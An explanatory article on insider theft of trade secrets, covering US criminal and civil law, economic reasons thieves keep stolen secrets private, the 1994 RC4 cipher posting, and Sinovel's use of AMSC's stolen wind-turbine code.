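# Insider Theft of Trade Secrets That Stayed in Private Use

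## What counts as insider trade secret theft, and what can happen to the stolen material?

Insider trade secret theft happens when someone a company has trusted with confidential information, usually an employee or contractor, takes it without permission for their own or someone else's benefit. The material may be software, engineering drawings or, in recent years, documents about artificial intelligence. It may go to a rival firm, the insider's own start-up or a foreign state. In the United States, the subject was left largely to state law until 1996, when Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act and made the theft a federal crime. In 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act also allowed owners to sue in federal court. Cases since then, including the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel's use of an American supplier's code and the Google engineer Linwei Ding's copying of AI files, have left a detailed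 record of how insiders get material out, but much less information about what happened to it next. In most of these cases, the material is not known to have been published.

### What makes information a trade secret

Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

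Reasonable measures to protect a trade secret need not be perfect. The Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Intellectual Property Crimes*, a manual for prosecutors, lists badges, network logs, confidentiality agreements and the encryption of source code among the usual precautions. It also cites a case in which guards at the plant, staff training and signed agreements were enough, even though Boeing had not kept its space shuttle antenna documents under lock and key. But an owner must take some care. Someone who takes an unlocked bicycle from a public park is still a thief, but someone who takes the bicycle's design plans from the same park might not be guilty under the Act if the owner did nothing to protect them.

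*Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (Judge José Cabranes, 2009), a case about the brakes on New York's subway cars, shows how a trade secret differs from a patent and a copyright. In return for publishing an invention, a patent holder can stop everyone else from using it for a fixed term, including people who invent it independently. The original patents on the brake unit had expired, so anyone could build what they described. But Faiveley's manufacturing drawings also contained tolerances, surface finishes and lubrication specifications that the company showed to few of its own employees and to no customers. Those remained trade secrets, which have no expiry date. Copyright would stop a rival from reproducing the drawings, but not from using a measurement it had obtained honestly.

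Honest means include taking the product apart and working backward, which lawyers call reverse engineering. Wabtec, a former licensee that went on making the brakes, said it had done exactly that. Its first attempt produced no usable drawings. Its second succeeded with help from an employee who had often handled Faiveley's drawings under the old licence, and Cabranes upheld the trial judge's view that Wabtec had likely misappropriated the secrets. (Wabtec was not an insider in the usual sense, but the rule is the same for a departing engineer.)

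### Source code, design documents and model weights

Insiders in the best-known cases took source code or design documents. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and edit. A company normally converts it into a version that computers can run and ships only that, so customers can use the software without seeing the source. Someone who has the source can read how the program works, change it and build new versions.

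Design documents are the drawings, specifications, test results and internal explanations that engineers use to make something. They are often less immediately useful than code because the recipient needs people who understand them, and usually a factory or a data centre.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a developer obtains by training an AI model on data. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough computing hardware has a working copy of the model without paying to train it. The weights are not instructions for training the next model. Congress's definition of a trade secret lists designs, programs and codes but not weights. However, it covers all forms of technical information, however stored, which seems easily broad enough to include a file of weights that the owner guards. A developer that posts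 its weights for anyone to download gives up their secrecy.

### The two federal crimes

Under the U.S. Code, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage cover the same acts: taking a secret or obtaining it by fraud; copying, downloading or sending it without authorisation; and receiving, buying or possessing it knowing it was stolen. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties as completed crimes. The Code mentions copying separately because the victim still has the original afterwards. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1125* explains that an unauthorised duplicate may destroy the original's value.

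The crimes differ in who is supposed to gain, and in the penalties.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent tied to one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know it will follow | Not an element |
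| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine, individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

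A court can exceed these fines and impose up to twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is higher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The overview also describes an unresolved dispute about what a thief has to know. The Justice Department holds that knowing the information was proprietary is enough, but some courts have required proof that the defendant knew it had the general attributes of a trade secret.

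A foreign company counts as a foreign beneficiary under § 1831 only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. But the government need not have asked for anything. Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer at General Electric who was also building two turbine businesses in China, hid 40 encrypted company files inside a picture of a sunrise and emailed it to himself. On appeal, he argued that economic espionage requires intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsors or coordinates. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), Judge William Nardini disagreed because the crime depends on what the defendant intends or knows, so "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one a government recruits.

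Zheng's case also shows that a conviction does not always establish that the files involved were trade secrets. The jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts of espionage and theft, and could not agree on the other seven. For the conspiracy count, prosecutors did not have to prove that the files were trade secrets, only that the conspirators believed they were.

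### Guilt without use

Neither crime requires the thief to use the material or give it to anyone. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, downloaded thousands of internal documents about its iDEN mobile phone system a few days before she was to fly to China on a one-way ticket. Customs agents stopped her at the airport in Chicago. She said she wanted the documents to refresh her own knowledge, and the trial judge made no finding that she meant to show them to anyone. He still convicted her of theft of trade secrets and sentenced her to 48 months in prison.

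In *United States v. Jin*, Judge Richard Posner (2013) upheld Jin's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that she intended to benefit someone else economically and knew Motorola would suffer, but not that Motorola had lost any money. Posner found both elements in her plans. She was going to work for a Chinese telecommunications company, where fresh knowledge of iDEN would help her career and her new employer, and Motorola would have had to warn customers that their communications might no longer be private. The reasoning about harm to Motorola seems stronger than the reasoning about benefit, which rests on a guess about how she would have behaved in a job she never started. But the statute concerns the taker's state of mind, and the court thought the evidence of Jin's was adequate.

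Merely knowing a secret is not a crime. An engineer may take general skill and experience to a competitor, and the Department of Justice's *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*, an earlier manual for prosecutors, says that exposure to a secret in an old job does not by itself prove theft. Carrying a secret away in memory can count as theft, but a case is much easier to prove when files were copied.

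### What a civil claim adds

The U.S. Code lets the owner of a misappropriated trade secret sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The owner can seek an injunction (a court order to stop) and compensation for its own losses and the other side's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead of that compensation. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice the damages on top of the original damages, plus legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, the court can have the material seized before the other side knows about the case. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

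Civil claims are also easier to prove. A defendant who acquires a secret is liable if they had reason to know that someone obtained it improperly, whereas the crimes require actual knowledge. The claimant only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In Jin's case, the judge believed she was guilty of economic espionage but acquitted her because the prosecution had not met the criminal standard. At sentencing, he applied the lower standard, as the law allowed, and counted the intended foreign benefit against her.

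One theft can lead to both a criminal and a civil case, with quite different results. According to *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2020), by the law firm Troutman, the former Waymo engineer Anthony Levandowski faced 33 criminal counts, one for each document, and pleaded guilty to one. His plea established what he admitted about that document. Waymo's civil suit against Uber over the same theft settled five days into the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. The settlement set out what Uber would pay and promise.

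### Why publication is different from private use

A trade secret must be secret by definition, so information that becomes generally known loses its protection. A thief who posts a stolen file online can therefore end the owner's protection against everyone, and an injunction cannot undo what competitors have learned. According to the Department of Justice, people who republish the file afterwards may commit no offence, provided they were not working with the thief. The thief remains liable because the information was still secret when it was taken. Protection can survive a posting if the copy was so obscure or short-lived that competitors never learned the contents.

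If a rival uses a stolen secret privately, the rest of the trade still doesn't know it, so the owner still has a trade secret, although the rival now has it too. Cabranes relied on the distinction between using a secret and spreading it in the subway case. He confined the presumption of irreparable harm, which supports an immediate injunction, to cases where the misappropriator threatens to spread the secret or otherwise ruin its value. Some trial judges had applied it to any misappropriation, because an earlier decision had said that a trade secret "once lost, is lost forever". Cabranes reasoned that a misappropriator that only wants to use the secret will often have the same incentive as the owner to keep it confidential, and that money can often compensate for the lost sales. The court set aside the injunction against Wabtec. Cabranes was reasoning about remedies and had no data on how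 often misappropriators keep the secrets they take confidential.

Private use can still ruin the owner. The information may legally remain a secret long after a cheaper competitor has taken the owner's customers.

Information also keeps its protection when its owner gives it to the government or the court for a criminal case, and judges can order the parties to keep it confidential. As a result, public court files may lack the technical detail that would show what a recipient did with the material.

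### Five possible fates

Stolen material can meet one of five fates, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Recovered or never used: investigators got the material back before anyone exploited it, as they did with the documents in Jin's luggage, or a forensic search or court finding shows that nobody put it to work. A seized laptop is weak evidence alone, since another copy may exist.
- Used by one recipient: the stolen code turns up in the recipient's product, or internal messages, an admission or a verdict shows that its engineers worked from the material. Wabtec's brakes belong here, with the word "likely" attached.
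- Passed on privately: the first recipient gave the material itself to another private holder. Emails with the files attached would show this, as would a copy on the second holder's computers. Selling a brake made from secret drawings is use; handing the drawings to the customer is an onward transfer.
- Published: someone released the material so that anyone could obtain it. The best evidence is the posted copy, or a reliable account of it. Where there is neither, the most one can normally say is that no publication is known.
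- Unknown: the evidence shows the taking, and perhaps a delivery, and then runs out. Zheng emailed General Electric files to his nephew in China and reminded him to delete them from the mailbox. His appeal turned on what he intended, so the court had no need to decide whether either of his companies ever built a seal from them.

If more than one thing happened to the stolen material, the case goes in the category for the widest spread that the evidence establishes. A case goes under "unknown" if use was alleged but nobody admitted it and no court tested the allegation, or if the conviction was only for taking the material.

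## Why would a thief keep a stolen secret instead of publishing it?

A trade secret is usually worth most to a firm when few other firms have it. A rival that steals one and then publishes it gives it to all its other competitors for free. This argument has to be pieced together from work on other questions. *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991) is about why the law forbids some ways of getting a secret and allows others, not what thieves do with the secrets they take. Older research on selling information also helps.

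### An illustration with imaginary figures

Suppose a secret manufacturing process earns its owner 100 a year while nobody else has it. If one rival gets a copy and both firms keep it to themselves, they compete and earn 35 each. If the process becomes public, any firm can use it, and each earns 5.

| Who has the secret | Owner earns | Rival earns | Person with no firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
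| Owner and one rival | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Everyone | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The rival gains 35 a year by stealing the process. Publishing it would cut that gain to 5, so silence is worth 30 a year to the rival. It is worth the same to the owner, who has already lost 65 and would lose another 30 if the process became public. The thief and the victim therefore both want to keep the process from everyone else, which is the common interest Judge Cabranes saw in the subway brake case. The exact figures don't matter much, because the rival will keep quiet as long as it earns more as one of two holders than as one of many.

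The rival would probably also lose money by selling a copy to a third firm in the same market. If three holders would earn 15 each, the newcomer would pay at most 15, which is less than the 20 the rival would lose. But selling to a firm in a country where the rival does no business would cost the rival very little, provided the buyer also keeps the secret. The argument against publishing is therefore stronger than the argument against selling a copy.

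Friedman and colleagues modelled the owner's side. In their model, a firm spends x on preventing theft and y on preventing accidental leaks and reverse engineering. It tries to minimise (p + q − pq)L + x + y, where p and q are the chances of losing the secret in these two ways and L is the cost of losing it. They used the same L for every kind of loss. In the illustration, though, L is 65 if a rival keeps the process private and 95 if someone publishes it, so an owner who expects publication should be willing to spend more on prevention.

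A person with no firm earns nothing from the process in any row of the table, and publishing it would neither lose nor earn them money. They therefore have no commercial reason to keep it secret, though that doesn't mean they will publish it. Many insiders start out in this position, and a start-up, a buyer or a new job then gives them a stake in secrecy.

### Finding a buyer

In the illustration, a rival should be willing to pay up to 35 a year for the process, but getting the money is harder. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Arrow also noted that any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. He was writing about inventors,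 who can get some help from patents and the courts, whereas a thief can hardly sue a customer for not paying.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, thinks the paradox is overstated because buyers can often judge in advance whether information is relevant to them. They doubt whether the seller can obtain it and will reliably hand it over. If that's right, an insider has a big advantage over a stranger when selling a secret, because a rival already knows roughly what a senior engineer at a competing firm works on.

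Sellers can also disclose only part of an idea. In the model in *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), an inventor does this and stakes some of their own wealth on the idea's success, which persuades buyers to bid for the rest. An inventor who can stake more has to disclose less. The stake might be a low salary combined with shares, which is common at start-ups. Someone paid this way loses money if the idea becomes public.

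An alternative is to reveal everything and charge for silence. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, summarised their earlier "blackmail model", in which an inventor shows an unprotected idea to one of two competing firms. That firm could use the idea without paying, but the inventor could then take it to the second firm, which would gain by having it. With the figures above, the first firm is better off paying the inventor about 35 and keeping about 65 than refusing and ending up with 35 as one of two holders.

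The model fits theft imperfectly because the original owner still has the secret, so the buyer never gets the whole market, and because it relies on enforceable contracts that pay out according to profits. A thief would have to settle for instalments or trust the buyer to pay. Even so, an insider who hopes to be paid has a good reason not to publish the secret, since nobody will pay for something they can download.

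A thief who takes a secret to a new job avoids much of the bargaining, because the employer gets the secret by hiring someone who can explain it. According to Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, a primary concern for most innovative companies is that employees will take what they know to a competitor or found one. An engineer like Jin, who was on her way to such a job, would be less useful to the new employer if every other company had the same documents.

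### Fear of detection, and states with something to hide

Publishing a secret alerts the owner to the leak and gives investigators a copy to compare with the original. Use inside a factory or a data centre is harder to detect, although Arrow thought any productive use of information would reveal at least some of it. Friedman and colleagues assumed that the threat of legal sanctions deters some thieves. That threat should also make the remaining thieves more discreet, but it has much less effect on someone who can publish without being identified.

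Governments have reasons other than profit to keep a stolen secret. Friedman and colleagues compared trade secret law with the rules of espionage, under which countries openly let each other's military attachés look around. They suggested that a country has to let its enemies see some of its strength to deter them, but that no country wants to reveal everything, because that might invite an attack. Although they were writing about a country's own secrets, the reasoning seems to apply to stolen ones too. Publishing a stolen design would show adversaries what the country can now build and how to build it themselves. It would also warn the owner to fix the security gap that let the design out, which the government may hope to use again.

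### Who gains from publication

The argument so far is about people who want to profit from a secret or hide that they have it. At least four kinds of people might have other motives.

An aggrieved employee may simply want to hurt the owner. Anton and Yao considered an inventor who has been cheated by one firm and reveals the idea to another out of spite. They set the possibility aside because it doesn't help explain how the two sides would bargain. It can't be set aside here, because in the illustration an engineer with a grudge and no buyer can cost the owner 95 a year at no commercial cost to themselves.

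Others publish because they think information should be free, and they can find some support in economics. Arrow argued that if passing on information costs nothing, it is best to give existing information to everyone. Friedman and colleagues noted that an owner's loss is partly a gain to competitors and consumers. Both works also contain the standard reply that people will invest less in discovery if they can't profit from it.

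An extortionist needs the secret to stay secret until negotiations fail. The owner should be willing to pay up to 95 a year to prevent publication, far more than the 35 a rival would pay for a copy. But if the owner refuses, publishing earns the extortionist nothing, while a rival might still buy. The threat to publish is therefore credible only if the extortionist is spiteful or wants the next victim to take them seriously. In the blackmail model, by contrast, the inventor's threat is credible because the inventor profits from carrying it out.

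Finally, a competitor might publish to destroy the owner's advantage. A competitor that can use the process has no reason to, since it would give up 30 a year. One that lacks the right factory, or is afraid of being caught with the files, might prefer that nobody had an advantage. Patent races offer a lawful parallel. *Strategic Disclosure*, a law review article, discusses legal scholar Gideon Parchomovsky's suggestion that a firm trailing in such a race has an incentive to publish its own research. Patent examiners judge an application against what is already public, so the disclosure can stop the leader from getting a patent. A firm that published a stolen secret would take all the legal risk but share the benefit with the rest of its industry, so I expect this to be rare.

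### The RC4 posting

A secret can become public when those commercial reasons for silence are missing, as RC4 did when someone published it anonymously in 1994. RC4 is a cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. Ron Rivest developed it in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which for seven years gave the details only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to O'Reilly's *Other Stream Ciphers and Real Random-Sequence Generators*. Microsoft, Apple, Lotus and Novell sold software containing it, but without the source code.

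On 9 September 1994, someone sent source code for the RC4 cipher to Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. The message went through an anonymous remailer, which removed the sender's details before forwarding it. By 14 September, Sterndark (1994) had reposted the code to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and copies soon appeared on download sites around the world. People with legitimate copies of RC4 tested the code and found it compatible.

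RSA warned that someone had misappropriated its trade secrets and threatened legal action. Its president, Jim Bidzos, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the FBI and the Customs Service were investigating (King, 1994, *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*). Eric (1994), a subscriber to the list, noticed in *RC4* that RSA had not stated in the warning that the posted code was its own. RSA kept claiming that RC4 was a trade secret, but by then anyone could download it.

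It isn't clear that an insider was responsible. King thought someone had apparently broken a nondisclosure agreement. *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (1994), an editorial in the programmers' magazine DDJ, considers that possibility alongside reverse engineering from shipped software, which RSA disputed, and even a search through RSA's rubbish. In *Re: legal status of RC4* (2000), McLellan described the code as reverse-engineered. He had been a consultant to RSA for years and had no obvious reason to favour that version, but he did not say how he knew. If he was right, RC4 is an example of a secret being published, but not of insider theft.

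The motive is uncertain too. In the opening lines, preserved in *Alleged RC4 source code (message header only)* (1994), the sender wrote only that they had tested the code and that it worked with RSA's toolkits. The choice of mailing list suggests ideology. Rochkind (1994), in *cypherpunks mentioned in Z Magazine*, passed on to the list an article by Mark Chen that described a faction called the Information Liberation Front, which used remailers to distribute expensive copyrighted literature, though Rochkind complained that the article had muddled many facts about the group. A grudge, or a wish to check the cipher for flaws, would fit the evidence about as well. The remailer removed most of the fear of detection, and there is no sign that the sender had a business that depended on RC4 staying secret.

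Publication hurt RSA less than the illustration suggests. Some customers had suspected that RC4 contained a trapdoor for eavesdroppers, and an analyst told King that disclosure might help the company by settling the question. Outsiders could now also look for real weaknesses. A year later, Baldwin (1995), in *RSA's comments on RC4 weak keys*, thanked one of them, Andrew Roos, for "excellent work" on the cipher. According to SecurityWeek, RC4 went on to be the standard way to encrypt web traffic for more than a decade.

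By 2000, hundreds of commercial products used unlicensed versions of RC4, often under the name ARC4, and McLellan knew of no case in which RSA had sued over one. Yet RSA had licensed its own toolkits to some 700 manufacturers and still defended the RC4 trademark. RSA sold tested software and a trusted name along with the secret, so it had more left to sell than the firm in the illustration, which earned all its money from the process.

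RSA nevertheless changed how it protected its ciphers. It had planned to give away the code for RC4's successor, RC5, for noncommercial use and charge businesses $500 or $1,000. DDJ reported that after the posting, Rivest and the company began to consider a patent. RSA eventually obtained two. In February 1996, RSA issued another warning because someone had published the source code of RC2, an older cipher it had also kept secret.

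## How did Sinovel use AMSC's wind-turbine code?

In 2011 Sinovel, a Beijing company then among the world's largest wind-turbine makers, obtained source code from an engineer at its American supplier, AMSC. Sinovel used the code to upgrade its turbines without paying AMSC, and a US jury convicted it of theft of trade secrets in 2018. The evidence of use is unusually direct, because investigators recovered the altered software from working turbines and messages in which the engineer and Sinovel's staff discussed it. The code is not known to have been published, and Sinovel had good reason to keep it private because it had about 80 competitors in China.

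### What the software did

Four professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded AMSC, originally American Superconductor, in 1987 to make superconducting power lines. *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012) recounts that the company lost money for decades before it turned to Chinese wind power. AMSC licensed whole turbine designs to manufacturers but made its money by selling them the electrical components afterwards, a company executive explained in an interview reprinted in *Chinese Firm Stole Turbine Code From US Company* (2014).

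One of those components, the programmable logic controller (PLC), is a small industrial computer that turns the turbine to face the wind and adjusts the angle of its blades. Another, the PM3000 power converter, helps regulate the flow of electricity to the grid. Each had its own software, and both used a feature called low voltage ride through. Without it, a turbine shuts down when the grid's voltage drops, perhaps because a tree has fallen on a line. In April 2011, 1,346 Chinese turbines suddenly shut down this way and disrupted the grid in two provinces.

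China was planning to require owners to add ride-through to existing turbines. All of Sinovel's existing 1.5-megawatt turbines ran on AMSC electronics, so AMSC expected that Sinovel would have to buy the upgrade from it. But Sinovel was short of money. The price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine had fallen by about 40%, while long-term contracts kept AMSC's prices steady. AMSC's share of the cost of a Sinovel turbine rose from about 12% in 2008 to 18% in 2011.

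AMSC depended even more on Sinovel, which provided over two-thirds of its $315 million revenue in 2010. That May, the two companies signed a $445 million contract for components through late 2013, and AMSC told its shareholders that it expected sales to Sinovel to keep rising for years.

By March 2011, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had agreed to buy more than $700 million of products and services in future. AMSC's *10-K* (2014), an annual report to the US securities regulator, similarly valued the undelivered components at about $720 million, but it put the debt at $62 million before value-added tax. It is unclear what makes up the difference.

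### Recruiting the engineer

Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer, headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's subsidiary in Klagenfurt, Austria. He had been travelling to China since 2006 and knew Sinovel's staff well. He felt undervalued, and his lawyer later told the Austrian court that the trips had strained his marriage, which failed, and that AMSC had then demoted him to customer service.

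In December 2010 Karabasevic sent his AMSC employment contract to people at Sinovel to review. By January they were looking for an apartment for him in Beijing. Sinovel offered him a six-year contract worth $1.7 million days before he copied the code, according to Fox Business' *Federal judge fines Chinese wind turbine maker $1.5 million*. Prosecutors alleged that the contract was for about double his salary and disguised who was hiring him. On paper he would work for a while for a Chinese turbine-blade maker, as CleanTechies' *Wind Turbine Case Not So Civil* explains.

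On 7 March 2011 Karabasevic downloaded the PM3000 source code from an AMSC computer in Middleton, Wisconsin, to one in Klagenfurt. He resigned three days later. On 31 March Sinovel refused a shipment of AMSC components without warning.

AMSC had tried to protect the turbine controller's source code by developing its software outside China and keeping the code on a server in Klagenfurt that nobody could reach from the internet. Only authorised staff had access, and they needed passwords and had to certify that they understood the confidentiality rules. These measures don't protect against a senior engineer who is allowed to open the files.

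### Turning the source into a working upgrade

Sinovel could already run some AMSC software without permission. Karabasevic said that Sinovel had "cracked" earlier versions before he helped, and Riley and Vance reported that its engineers had decrypted a copy they obtained in 2010. But a decrypted copy could do only what the original did, so Sinovel needed the source code and someone who understood it to add ride-through.

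Karabasevic supplied both. He told Austrian police that he began work in the Beijing apartment on 10 May and spent five days there, then went to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to try the code on real turbines. When Su Liying, the deputy director of Sinovel's research and development department, complained about error messages, he modified the code to remove them, according to Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets*. Prosecutors alleged that Sinovel then ran a successful test with a simulated voltage drop, and that one of its employees told Karabasevic on Skype that the success was "all because of you".

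He also had to defeat AMSC's encryption and the code it had added to stop the software working after a two-week trial. The version on Sinovel's turbines had both protections disabled, according to Seyfarth's *AMSC/Sinovel Industrial Espionage Thriller Takes a Procedural Detour, Threatening U.S. Criminal Prosecution* (2013), a law firm's summary of the charges.

The whole job took only about three months from the download, under favourable circumstances. Sinovel had a fleet of turbines built around AMSC's hardware, and the man adapting the software was one of AMSC's most valuable engineers. A recipient with only the files would probably have needed much longer.

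### How AMSC found out

In June 2011 three AMSC technicians climbed a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert to look into a fault. AMSC had been testing a new version of its software on the turbine. The software was supposed to shut the turbine down when the trial ended several weeks earlier, but the blades were still turning. The technicians copied the software and sent it to Klagenfurt, where their colleagues concluded that Sinovel was running an altered version and must have had access to the source code.

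AMSC narrowed the suspects to three employees in Klagenfurt. Log files showed that someone had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 and 10 June, and two of the three were not in China on those days. The third, Karabasevic, was using up his holiday before leaving the company. He still had a company email account and had been opening it from computers in China whose network addresses matched Sinovel's offices, factories and wind sites.

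Forensic specialists then recovered data he had tried to wipe from his company laptop. They found hundreds of messages between him and three Sinovel employees, including an email in which he sent one of them source code. AMSC confronted him on 30 June, and Austrian police arrested him the next day. He confessed and consented to a search of the Beijing apartment. The search turned up two notebook computers, an external hard drive and, in a locked closet, the $1.7 million contract, which Sinovel's president, Han Junliang, had signed.

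AMSC was lucky in one respect. It still had people servicing Sinovel's turbines three months after Sinovel had stopped buying from it, and the stolen software happened to be on a machine that AMSC was using for its own test. (A rival's factory would not have let them in.)

### The Massachusetts turbines

Sinovel also put the software in turbines it exported to the United States. Shepard (2013), in *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets*, reported that four of them were in Charlestown, Fairhaven and Scituate, Massachusetts, less than 40 miles from AMSC's headquarters. FBI agents searched Sinovel turbines in the state in March, May and December 2012, and the turbines' American builders and operators cooperated. Ailworth (2018), in *Trial Over Theft of Wind Technology Spotlights U.S.-China Tensions*, reported that an analysis found the software on the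 four turbines was modified from what Karabasevic had taken from AMSC.

These searches greatly strengthened the prosecution's case. The Gobi copy came from AMSC, which had an obvious interest in the result, whereas the FBI collected the Massachusetts evidence itself under a warrant. That evidence also connected the theft to turbines Sinovel had sold to customers, rather than to a single test machine.

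The number of turbines that got the software is less certain. AMSC claimed in a Beijing copyright suit that the stolen code was in more than 1,000 turbines by July 2011, and its chief executive, Daniel McGahn, assumed the number had grown since. Sinovel had a reason to upgrade its whole fleet, and the figure may well be right, but it came from the party seeking damages.

### Sinovel's position

Sinovel called Karabasevic's account "completely false" and said it had never bought secrets from him, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. It said it had to develop its own ride-through system because AMSC had failed to deliver upgrades on time, and that it had 800 engineers and did not need AMSC's technology.

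Sinovel also said that AMSC's products were substandard, and brought counterclaims that eventually came to about $207 million. Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that Sinovel repeated its complaint about the products in a stock exchange filing shortly before the verdict. After the verdict, it promised to defend its legal rights. By 2015 it was claiming a "complete victory" over AMSC in the Chinese courts, though some litigation there was still going on three years later.

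The complaint about AMSC's products could be partly true, since suppliers do deliver late and a customer with too many unsold turbines has reason to be strict about specifications. But that would explain only why Sinovel stopped buying, not why its turbines were running AMSC's software with the encryption switched off. The claim of independent development is very hard to reconcile with the messages and the contract.

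### Convictions and penalties

Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Klagenfurt in September 2011. The court sentenced him to a year in jail and two years' probation, and ordered him to pay AMSC about $270,000. The Austrian indictment had put the damage at at least €6 million and described the offence as industrial espionage for the benefit of a foreign country.

In June 2013 American prosecutors charged Sinovel, Karabasevic, Su and Zhao Haichun, a Sinovel technology manager, with conspiracy, wire fraud and theft of trade secrets under § 1832. They did not try to prove that a foreign government was involved, although the Chinese state owned 18% of Sinovel, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Sinovel Wind Grp. Co., Ltd v. Crabb* (2015). That decision concerned Sinovel's long attempt to avoid a trial. Prosecutors had delivered the summons to Sinovel's American subsidiary, which Sinovel dissolved soon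 afterwards. Sinovel argued that delivery to the subsidiary did not count as serving the parent company. The trial judge disagreed, and the appeals court refused to intervene before a verdict.

Sinovel stood trial alone; Su and Zhao were in China, and Karabasevic had moved to Serbia. On 24 January 2018, after an 11-day trial in Madison, Wisconsin, the jury convicted the company of all three crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

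Judge James Peterson sentenced Sinovel on 6 July. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, he found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million but fined the company $1.5 million. The department called this the statutory maximum but didn't show how it arrived at the figure. Five years earlier, it had said the fine on each count could reach twice the loss, and Ailworth had put the possible total at $4.8 billion.

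Restitution was larger. Three days before the sentence, Sinovel had agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, and the court adopted that amount.

| Payment | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| First instalment to AMSC | $32.5 million | Paid 4 July 2018 |
| Second instalment to AMSC | $25 million | Due by 6 May 2019; AMSC announced receipt on 27 December 2018 |
| Payment to other victims | $850,000 | Due within the year of probation |

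The other victims were wind-turbine operators in Massachusetts, according to the law firm Orrick. They had unknowingly bought machines containing stolen software.

### What AMSC lost

AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first three months of 2011 to $9 million in the next three, according to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). The company later closed a plant in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said that it lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, and that its market value dropped from about $1.6 billion to about $200 million.

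Not all of this followed directly from the copying. AMSC's shares lost 40% in a single day in April 2011, after the company announced that Sinovel had stopped buying and two months before it knew of any theft. Investors were reacting to the loss of a customer that AMSC depended on too heavily. AMSC also blamed a weak wind market for some of the job cuts it made up to 2014. The theft contributed to those losses mainly by making it easier for Sinovel to stop buying from AMSC. The timing is consistent with this, since the download came a little over three weeks before Sinovel refused the shipment. But Sinovel did not have a finished upgrade until June, so it must have been fairly confident that Karabasevic would deliver.

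The $57.5 million settlement was about a tenth of the loss the judge found, and less than the $62 million that AMSC said Sinovel already owed it for components. The agreement describes both instalments as "overdue payment", so Sinovel in effect paid most of that bill seven years late.

### What became of the code

Sinovel also received a licence under the settlement, which AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018) reproduces. The licence carried no fee as long as Sinovel paid both instalments. It did, so the licence did not lapse for non-payment. The licence terms differ between the two programs.

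| | Turbine controller (PLC) | PM3000 power converter |
|---|---|---|
| Where AMSC kept the source code | Klagenfurt, Austria | Middleton, Wisconsin |
| What Karabasevic did, in AMSC's account | Gave Sinovel portions of the source | Used source code to write a modification that got round the encryption |
| What the licence allows | Using, copying and changing the program, with its source code | Using and copying the compiled program only |

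Sinovel can therefore lawfully read and change three versions of the controller software, including C12 1.4.3, the version Karabasevic had upgraded for the company. It may use the software only in doubly fed turbines, a common design in which the converter handles just part of the generator's power.

The licence does not cover the PM3000 source code, which Karabasevic copied on 7 March 2011. The two companies also excluded it from the claims they gave up, so AMSC kept the right to sue over it. The agreement does not require Sinovel to return or delete any copy. It is not entirely clear that Sinovel's engineers ever had the source code, because Karabasevic could have compiled the modified program himself and sent them the result. Either way, prosecutors established that software built from the source code ended up in Sinovel's turbines.

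Dalian Guotong Electric, a maker of power converters, is the only other firm that might have received AMSC's software. Han helped set it up in 2010 and became its chairman, and Sinovel took a 20% stake. In July 2011 AMSC's investigators opened a Sinovel turbine and found that the original converter had been replaced with a Guotong one almost identical to AMSC's. Riley and Vance reported that the Guotong converter ran AMSC control software that Sinovel had obtained and decrypted the year before, so this copy predated Karabasevic's download.

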